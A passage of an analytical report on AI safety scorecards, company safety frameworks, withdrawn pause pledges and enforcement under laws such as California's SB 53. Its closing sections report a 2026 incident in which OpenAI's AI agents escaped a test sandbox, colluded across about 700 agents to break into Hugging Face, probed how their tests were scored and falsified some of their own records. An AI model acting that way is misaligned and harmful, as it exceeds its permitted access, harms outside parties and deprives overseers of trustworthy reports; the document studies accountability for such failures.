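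Stein-Perlman also started a sister site to analyse companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, Stein-Perlman called it "approximately the only analysis" of such tests. By that account, few outsiders were checking whether the published evidence supported companies' claims. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the main scorecard in September 2025, so its scores are now more than a year old.

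### Transparency scores that rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures whether developers of foundation models, large AI models that can serve many purposes, have published particular information. Outsiders can observe this directly. Each of the index's 100 indicators covers whether a company has disclosed a fact such as the energy it used to train its main model, its thresholds for unacceptable risk or the names of outside testers.

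The index is meant to measure publication, so the score is inflated only if someone reads it as a measure of safety. A company earns the point for risk thresholds by disclosing them, whether or not they are sensible.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third and latest edition of the index and compares it with the first two.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | How the researchers got the information |
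|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports submitted by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Companies' reports for seven, the researchers' own searches for six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, in which the companies published previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of these points took little effort to earn, such as when several companies stated that they did not use human labour to create training data. Other points came from companies disclosing for the first time how much computing power and hardware they had used to train their main models. The scorecard therefore increased the disclosure it measured, at least for a year.

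The average score fell by about 17 points in 2025, for several reasons. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that the researchers added indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, so a company could publish the same information as before and lose points. The group of companies also changed. xAI and Midjourney entered with 14 points each, and without them the average would have been about five points higher, at about 45.5.

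Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. Stricter questions probably would not have affected companies so unequally unless their disclosure habits also differed. Measuring how much of each loss came from reduced disclosure would require scores for both years on the same questions.

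Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, the reputational pressure from a scorecard can get a company to roughly match its rivals but not to surpass them.

The idea is plausible but untested. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not members of the forum, yet they were also in the middle group. The big developers share other reasons to limit what they publish, including commercial secrecy and lawsuits over training data. A good early rank has not kept companies open, either. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

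Demand from business customers may be a stronger incentive for openness than reputation. The three highest scorers, IBM (95 points), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy. Releasing model weights is a weaker sign of openness. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also release weights, averaged 30.

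The evidence modestly supports counting signatures. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that did not, mostly because they published more about how their models are used and the policies governing that use. Signing may have encouraged disclosure, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Companies that wrote their own reports for the researchers also scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to effort. A low score can therefore mean that a company had little to disclose, refused to disclose what it had, or made little effort to report.

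### Scorecards that borrow from each other

The transparency index and the AI Safety Index both rank Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and place xAI and Mistral near the bottom. This agreement is not strong confirmation, because the scorers relied on much of the same evidence.

The Future of Life Institute's own experts graded Safety Frameworks, but they used indicators developed by SaferAI and drew on evidence it supplied. The institute's list of technical safety research builds on AI Lab Watch and adds later papers and missing companies. Two of the institute's four sources of safety benchmarks come from the Stanford centre that produces the transparency index. The institute's index and the transparency index also share several questions, such as whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, pays people who find flaws or protects whistleblowers. In most cases, the answers come from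 the same company documents.

The national rankings also reuse scores from company scorecards. The *Global Index for AI Safety* uses the institute's 2024 grades. Yi Zeng, who leads the team behind that ranking, now sits on the institute's panel. Stanford HAI's annual report reprints the transparency index's averages of 37, 58 and 40 under a headline finding that AI companies "grew less transparent this year". Someone who reads both the index and the report might count the same finding twice.

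As with the national indices, shared evidence can exaggerate agreement. Suppose each of two scores is the sum of three unrelated parts: a company's true safety, with a variance of 1; an error from misleading company documents, also with a variance of 1; and the scorer's own error, with a variance of 0.5. If both scorers read the same documents, the correlation between their scores is

(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.8

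If the two scores' documentary errors were independent, the correlation between the scores would be 1 / 2.5 = 0.4. Sharing the documents doubles that correlation without making either score more accurate, since each score's correlation with true safety is about 0.63 in both cases.

Scorers also disagree when they look at similar evidence. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute's experts ranked Anthropic ahead of Google DeepMind on Existential Safety, giving Anthropic a D, Google DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F. The categories differ somewhat because the institute's also includes research, but both scorers had to judge from outside whether a company's plan would work, without being able to watch the company carry it out.

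## What does a score for a safety framework tell us?

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. The number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

### What a framework contains

A typical framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, lists the safeguards that each threshold triggers, gives the conditions for a pause and names the people who decide. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is a fairly clear example, and the Future of Life Institute summarises it in the grading sheets for its index.

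OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. One Critical threshold for AI research is an advance as large as the step from o1 to o3, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and sometimes deeper ones, such as attacks by outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and recommends what to do. A model at the High threshold needs security controls and safeguards against misuse. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The company's leaders decide, and can do so without the advisory group, but the board can reverse their decision.

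Other companies fill in the same parts differently. Google DeepMind matches each threshold to a level of computer security defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A model that could automate AI research requires level 4, while one that could help with cyberattacks requires a little more than level 2.

### A firm clause and a loose one

OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical threshold. An outsider could check whether OpenAI has declared a model Critical and then kept developing it, but only from what OpenAI discloses, and OpenAI itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it announced a crossing and continued development without the required safeguards, though, anyone could see that it had broken its commitment.

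xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". An outsider could see whether a public system had gone offline. If xAI left a dangerous system running, though, it would not have broken the clause, because "may" promises nothing and xAI judges which risks are unjustifiable.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gave xAI and OpenAI 50% each for their pause policies. It criticised xAI's policy for heavily hedged wording and OpenAI's for not covering the withdrawal of models already in use. Two clauses can therefore earn the same score even if one binds a company much more than the other.

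### SaferAI's scores for 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI drew up 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and applied each one to 12 companies, producing 780 scores. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the practice, 50% means it covers the practice moderately well, and 100% means there is almost no room for improvement. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two more reviewed the results. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

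The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company accepts and where it sets its thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
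| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
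| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **20%** | **21%** | **17%** | **16%** |
| **Best practice of every peer** | **54%** | **75%** | **54%** | **39%** | **47%** |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the highest-scoring practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could raise their scores a great deal by borrowing clauses that a rival has already published. Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) wrote the best clause on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies. They also suggest that a company can publish ambitious promises more easily when its models are unlikely to put those promises to the test.

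All 12 companies did badly on some criteria. Nine scored zero on finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored no more than 10%. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.

Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that organisations in one industry will look alike on paper. The rapid spread of frameworks fits that prediction, but their contents do not, since their scores range from 8% to 34%. Companies seem to have copied the idea of having a framework more closely than any particular set of promises.

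### Who can say no?

The governance scores show whether a framework gives anyone besides the chief executive the job of questioning a risky decision.

| Feature of the framework | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the 12 score at least 50% |
| Dedicated executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight score zero, so the median is 0% |
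| Risk committee of managers | 90% (G42) | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, the rest zero |
| Board committee overseeing risk | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | Nine score 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven score zero |
| External audit | 90% (G42) | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, the rest 25% or less |

Most companies therefore say how they will make a decision, but few name an independent person or body to challenge it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and oversees the policy, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that officer checks the decision-makers or is one of them. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures reduced risk.

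Governance should be the easiest group to improve on paper, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and audit committees for decades. Leaving it out would also change the ranking. OpenAI would average 33% on the other three groups and Anthropic 29%, while G42 would drop from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

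### Two limits that SaferAI admits

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does. A company with strong precautions and a short framework would score too low, and one that ignored its detailed framework would score too high. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

SaferAI also counted research papers and system cards in its first ratings, in 2024. It stopped because they may describe something a company did only once and because large companies publish more of them. This made the comparison fairer, but nearly all the criteria are now commitment indicators. In the earlier formula, w is close to 1, so the score is roughly P and contains almost no information about D, the delivery score. Inflation could be large at one company and negative at another with the same score.

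They also admit that they score whether a company has made a commitment, not the commitment's quality. A company can get credit for setting a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise. For example, xAI counts misuse as catastrophic if it causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both got at least half marks for stating what they want to prevent, although some disasters that meet xAI's definition would not meet OpenAI's.

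Companies can rank differently when scored on their documents than when scored on their conduct. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and testing, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### How companies rewrote their pledges to pause

Anthropic's first policy implied that the company would stop training or deploying a model if it could not keep the risk acceptable. A footnote made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to let itself lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The pledge was therefore conditional well before Anthropic dropped it.

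Anthropic did so in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the other changes. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and made a few promises that hold whatever its rivals do. It turned stronger measures, including security able to stop theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors lagged, while the new one sets a lower standard that Anthropic will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

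In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is continuing. It also published a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because it adds little risk to what competitors already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

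OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's panel. OpenAI still promises to halt at its Critical threshold, but its 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. If it does, it must announce the change, avoid raising the overall risk of severe harm and keep its safeguards stronger than those developers' safeguards. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, of September 2025, lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. The panel considers the company's earlier pause commitments effectively void. Meta had clearly promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, though only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Meta published a new framework in April 2026, and the panel judged that the company had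 weakened its commitment.

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because this would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

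Critics reply that if every company adopts a condition of this kind and may fall to the level of its least careful rival, one careless company sets the standard for all of them. Members of the Future of Life Institute's panel raised this objection about all the developers, not just Anthropic. It is weaker where a company keeps a fixed minimum, as Anthropic does with its current safeguards. Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is competition, then by its own argument Anthropic has a duty to campaign harder for regulation. They also object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and usually decides what to redact.

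Later revisions partly address that last objection. In April 2026, according to its changelog, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The company also reported meeting two roadmap goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is easier than improving security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

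### Does a rating fall when a company withdraws a promise?

SaferAI lowered individual scores after xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their safety frameworks in 2025. In February, xAI had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, it had dropped both promises and wrote that it "may notify" the authorities. Google DeepMind removed a figure, a doubling of the pace of AI research, from one of its thresholds and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

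The overall scores hardly changed. In July 2025, before both rewrites, SaferAI rated xAI at 18% and Google DeepMind at 20%. In the later study, they scored 16% and 20%. Anthropic's score fell from 35% to 34% without a rewrite, so part of xAI's small drop may come from rescoring.

Changing one criterion has little effect on a score that averages 65 of them. SaferAI gave Anthropic's old pause policy 50%. If all the criteria had equal weight, cutting that to zero would lower the company's overall score by 50/65, or about 0.8 points. If the pause policy made up a quarter of its group, and the group a quarter of the total, the loss would be about 3 points. Anthropic could offset either loss with new promises on other criteria.

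The study covers the version of Anthropic's policy before 3.0. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the table above is best read as a 2025 baseline.

The institute's own grades also fail to track the withdrawals.

| Company | Safety Frameworks grade, December 2025 | July 2026 | New framework in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes, without the pause pledge |
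| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | No |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| xAI | D+ | D | No |

Anthropic's grade rose after it dropped its pledge, even though panel members criticised the retreat. They credited the company for detailed thresholds and outside reviews. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, and xAI's grade fell although its framework had not changed. A one-step change in a grade is therefore weak evidence about any particular promise.

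### Can a rating punish honesty?

Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused when the time came, kept it and used the exception to carry on, or dropped it and explained why. They were wary of the new version at first but came to prefer dropping the pledge, because they thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

A scorer who reads only documents would treat the first two choices alike until a crisis, and would mark down the third. That punishes a company for correcting a false impression and gives other companies a reason to leave in place promises they don't expect to keep.

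Still, a lower score can be fair. As Williams and Freund acknowledge, the old pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and a Risk Report that discloses high risk will not cause the same outcry. If a rating measures what the public can hold a company to, Anthropic gave something up and should lose points. But the deduction misleads readers who take the rating as a measure of how safe the company is, because no existing safeguard became weaker.

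Stelling and colleagues make a similar distinction. Frameworks can help a company work out how to manage new risks, which requires freedom to revise its plans, or they can let outsiders hold it to account, which requires firm wording. They conclude that current frameworks suit the first purpose better. They also credit Anthropic with explaining its revision at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for theirs. A scorer could list withdrawn promises separately, with the company's reasons, so that an average score doesn't hide them.

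### The case for scoring promises

A published promise gives others a standard by which to judge a company later. Critics could not have shown that Anthropic had retreated, or that Google DeepMind had removed its figure, if the earlier versions had not been on record. A company that had never published a framework could have made the same decisions without anyone noticing. Six companies that pledged at or after the Seoul summit to publish one, including Mistral and Z.ai, still had not done so when SaferAI carried out its study.

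Scoring also makes it harder to claim that a commitment is impractical. If one company names an executive risk officer or sets a timetable for its tests, its rivals have to explain why they cannot. Companies do sometimes act on their thresholds. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported in 2025 that they had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

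The strongest reason to count promises is that governments can make them binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain similar requirements for frameworks.

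SB 53 does not set a safe threshold or require anyone to pause. Companies may revise their frameworks, but they must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks in 2025, before this requirement existed.

Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to test four models every quarter and skips one quarter, that could count as one violation or four, with a maximum penalty of $1 million or $4 million. The law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The damage to a company's reputation may matter more than the fine.

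### Why liability may encourage vague promises

A company reduces its legal risk by promising less. If it promises to test every three months, a missed test is easy to prove. If it promises to test "as appropriate", the state's attorney general would first have to show that a test was appropriate. SaferAI gives a higher rating for the firm promise, but a company's lawyers may care more about the penalty than about a few points in a ranking.

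There is no proof yet that SB 53 has had this effect. xAI replaced many firm promises with "may" in August 2025, a month before the governor signed the law, but its motive is unknown. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. If courts treat only that document as the framework under SB 53, Anthropic may face no penalty for breaking the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

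The compliance document is more precise than the voluntary policy about large-scale harm. It gives figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, that closely follow the statute. It also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy's thresholds do not. Legal duties can therefore make a framework more specific when lawmakers spell out what it must contain.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further in that direction. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, they must set "clear and measurable" thresholds, explain why these keep people safe, and leave a margin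 for error. They must also run open-ended tests of their models for unexpected behaviour. Nine of the 12 companies SaferAI rated scored zero on a similar practice.

A company that sends its framework to the AI Office does not have to publish it in full. Mistral has signed the Code but has not published a framework, so European regulators may have one that no scorer has seen.

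## Have AI companies done what they said they would?

The White House secured eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the 16 signatories had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024.

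On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83%. Apple came last with four, or 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for individual commitments varied just as widely.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and still got full marks |
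| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Every company got a point for joining a government-run consortium |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks |

In one passage, Wang and colleagues give the average score for securing weights as 22.9%, which is higher than their other results allow. Each of the 16 companies could earn three points, for a total of 48. Eleven scored zero and the other five scored at most two points each, so the group could have earned no more than 10 points, or 21%.

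### What a zero and a one mean

Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published, and left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company that scored zero may therefore have acted without saying so publicly, especially on securing model weights, where secrecy may be prudent. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company scored one if it published a good enough account of having done something, and nobody visited to check that the account was true.

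Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a constructive step even when their other conduct conflicted with it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

Companies earned some points without any effort. The eight companies without audio or image models received 32 points for labelling, and companies received another 16 for joining the consortium. Excluding those points and the questions behind them would lower the average score by about five percentage points. Consortium membership is also a weak measure of what a company shares, since all 16 companies belonged but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

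A company could score low without breaking a promise. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so a company that never built such a model was not bound by most of the list. The wording was also loose enough that the two coders disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores before the whole team settled them. One promise was to "empower" trust and safety teams, and the coders found adequate evidence of that only at Google and Inflection.

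A high score also doesn't show that signing changed anything, because nobody had recorded what the companies were doing beforehand. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The six include the largest developers, which probably would have had more safety staff and published more documents even without a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly to show what they did differently.

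### Four promises and what followed

Nobody appears to have scored the White House commitments again since then. The Future of Life Institute reached a similar verdict a year later. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributed the shortfall to the uneven depth, specificity and quality of the measures companies had put in place. Such a broad verdict is hard to check, but some promises were tied to a date or a product.

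| Promise | Kept | Late, missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, among others | xAI published only a draft by the deadline; Mistral and Z.ai had published nothing by July 2026 |
| Publish a safety report with each major model | Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), OpenAI with GPT-5 (August 2025) | Google, three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025); xAI, six weeks after Grok 4 (July 2025) |
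| Let government institutes test models before release | Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), OpenAI with o1 (December 2024) | Little access in the first months after the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park |
| Share information about dangers and failures | Anthropic on a spying campaign that used its model (2025) | OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack (July 2026), after the victim had gone public |

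The promise to publish a framework, made around the Seoul summit, is the best evidence that a pledge can change behaviour. Companies promised a specific document by the Paris summit of February 2025, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs that month. xAI said it would finish its draft within three months but took six. However, publication is the easiest of the four promises to keep, and it only requires a company to write down what it intends to do.

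The promise to report on new models led to arguments over what counts as a release. Google first made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an "experimental" model, without a safety report. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. No official body ruled on the dispute, because none is responsible for enforcing voluntary pledges. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. That was arguably consistent with the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than existing ones.

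Government access to AI models before release improved with time. Companies and governments had agreed on the principle at Bletchley Park, but testing became more regular only after OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. A scorer would have found mostly a promise in early 2024 but published test results a year later. This supports the argument that some commitments turn into capacity over time, at least when a government has built an institute that can do the testing.

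Companies have also kept promises in their own frameworks. According to Bengio and colleagues, three developers added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, including tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. However, the evidence comes from the developers' own reports.

### Alleged breaches and who decides

OpenAI seems to have broken its pledge to give its superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that share. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would confirm or refute the report, and no outsider had the authority to demand them.

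Laws such as California's SB 53 were supposed to make AI companies keep their safety promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute is an early example of how a company can benefit from unclear wording in its own framework. California does not appear to have made a public finding.

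SB 53 also requires large developers to notify the state's emergency services office of critical safety incidents within 15 days. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and does not cover the kind of safety test that led to OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The reports that the law requires go to the state, not to the public.

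European law may have a similar gap. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggested that this duty may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. The Act's duties generally apply to models on the EU market. The EU does not appear to have published a finding on the question.

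State attorneys general have relied on older and broader laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. That case concerns a product the public already uses, while the events of July 2026 involved models OpenAI was still testing.

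### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, AI agents running on several of them escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The day before, OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted material on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

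OpenAI invited in two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. About 7% of the agents' records that METR assessed contained small falsifications by the agents, so a developer's own logs can be imperfect evidence of what its models did.

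This investigation examined a company far more closely than any scorecard has, though OpenAI set its terms. The investigators spent six days at the company over three visits, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of what individual agents did. OpenAI chose the period and the questions, and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own systems, and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose the terms and said it knew of no important removals beyond those it had marked. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

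METR admitted two limitations that matter to anyone who would treat such an investigation as proof. Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, which influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings. The Decoder reported that it later called for wider access in such cases, including the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour.

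OpenAI published its account on 26 August, the same day as METR. According to The Next Web, an internal team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment, and the tests continued after an alert in June. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company blamed the models' behaviour as much as its own security.

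A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California issued subpoenas and then sued on 16 November.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when in fact it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give details of every incident. Bonta brought the suit under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, rather than SB 53. Promises can therefore have legal consequences even where the AI statute does not apply, because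 a company that misdescribes its precautions may be misleading its customers.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Pusateri added that OpenAI took the problem seriously and had worked constructively with the attorney general's office to share information. But the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with a "smattering" of public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has ruled on either account. If the state's is right, the attorney general struggled to get, even with subpoenas, information that scorecards request in a voluntary survey.

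### What one incident can show about a grade

In the same month as the attack, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave OpenAI a C+ for Risk Assessment, the joint-highest grade in that domain. No company scored above a C+ overall either. A serious failure at a company with a mediocre grade is not especially surprising, so the attack is weak evidence that the panel was wrong. It mainly shows that ranking first should not be read as a pass.

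The panel also could not have known about the warning signs, even with strict scoring and the right question. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, a few days after OpenAI's staff first noticed the problem and almost three months before the company made it public.

A harder problem for the index is that the attack began during the kind of test that earns credit. A company that doesn't measure whether its models can hack deserves a worse grade, but the same test can put outsiders at risk if the company does not contain the model or act on alarms. So a scorer needs to know which tests a company runs, how it runs them, and what happens when staff report a problem. At OpenAI, people noticed and an alert went off, but the tests continued.

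Whether the incident should lower OpenAI's place in the ranking depends on how likely other companies' failures are to come to light. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful company has a 10% chance of a serious escape in a given year, and a careless one has a 20% chance. If every escape becomes public, news of one lowers the probability that the company is careful from 50% to 33%:

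(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.33

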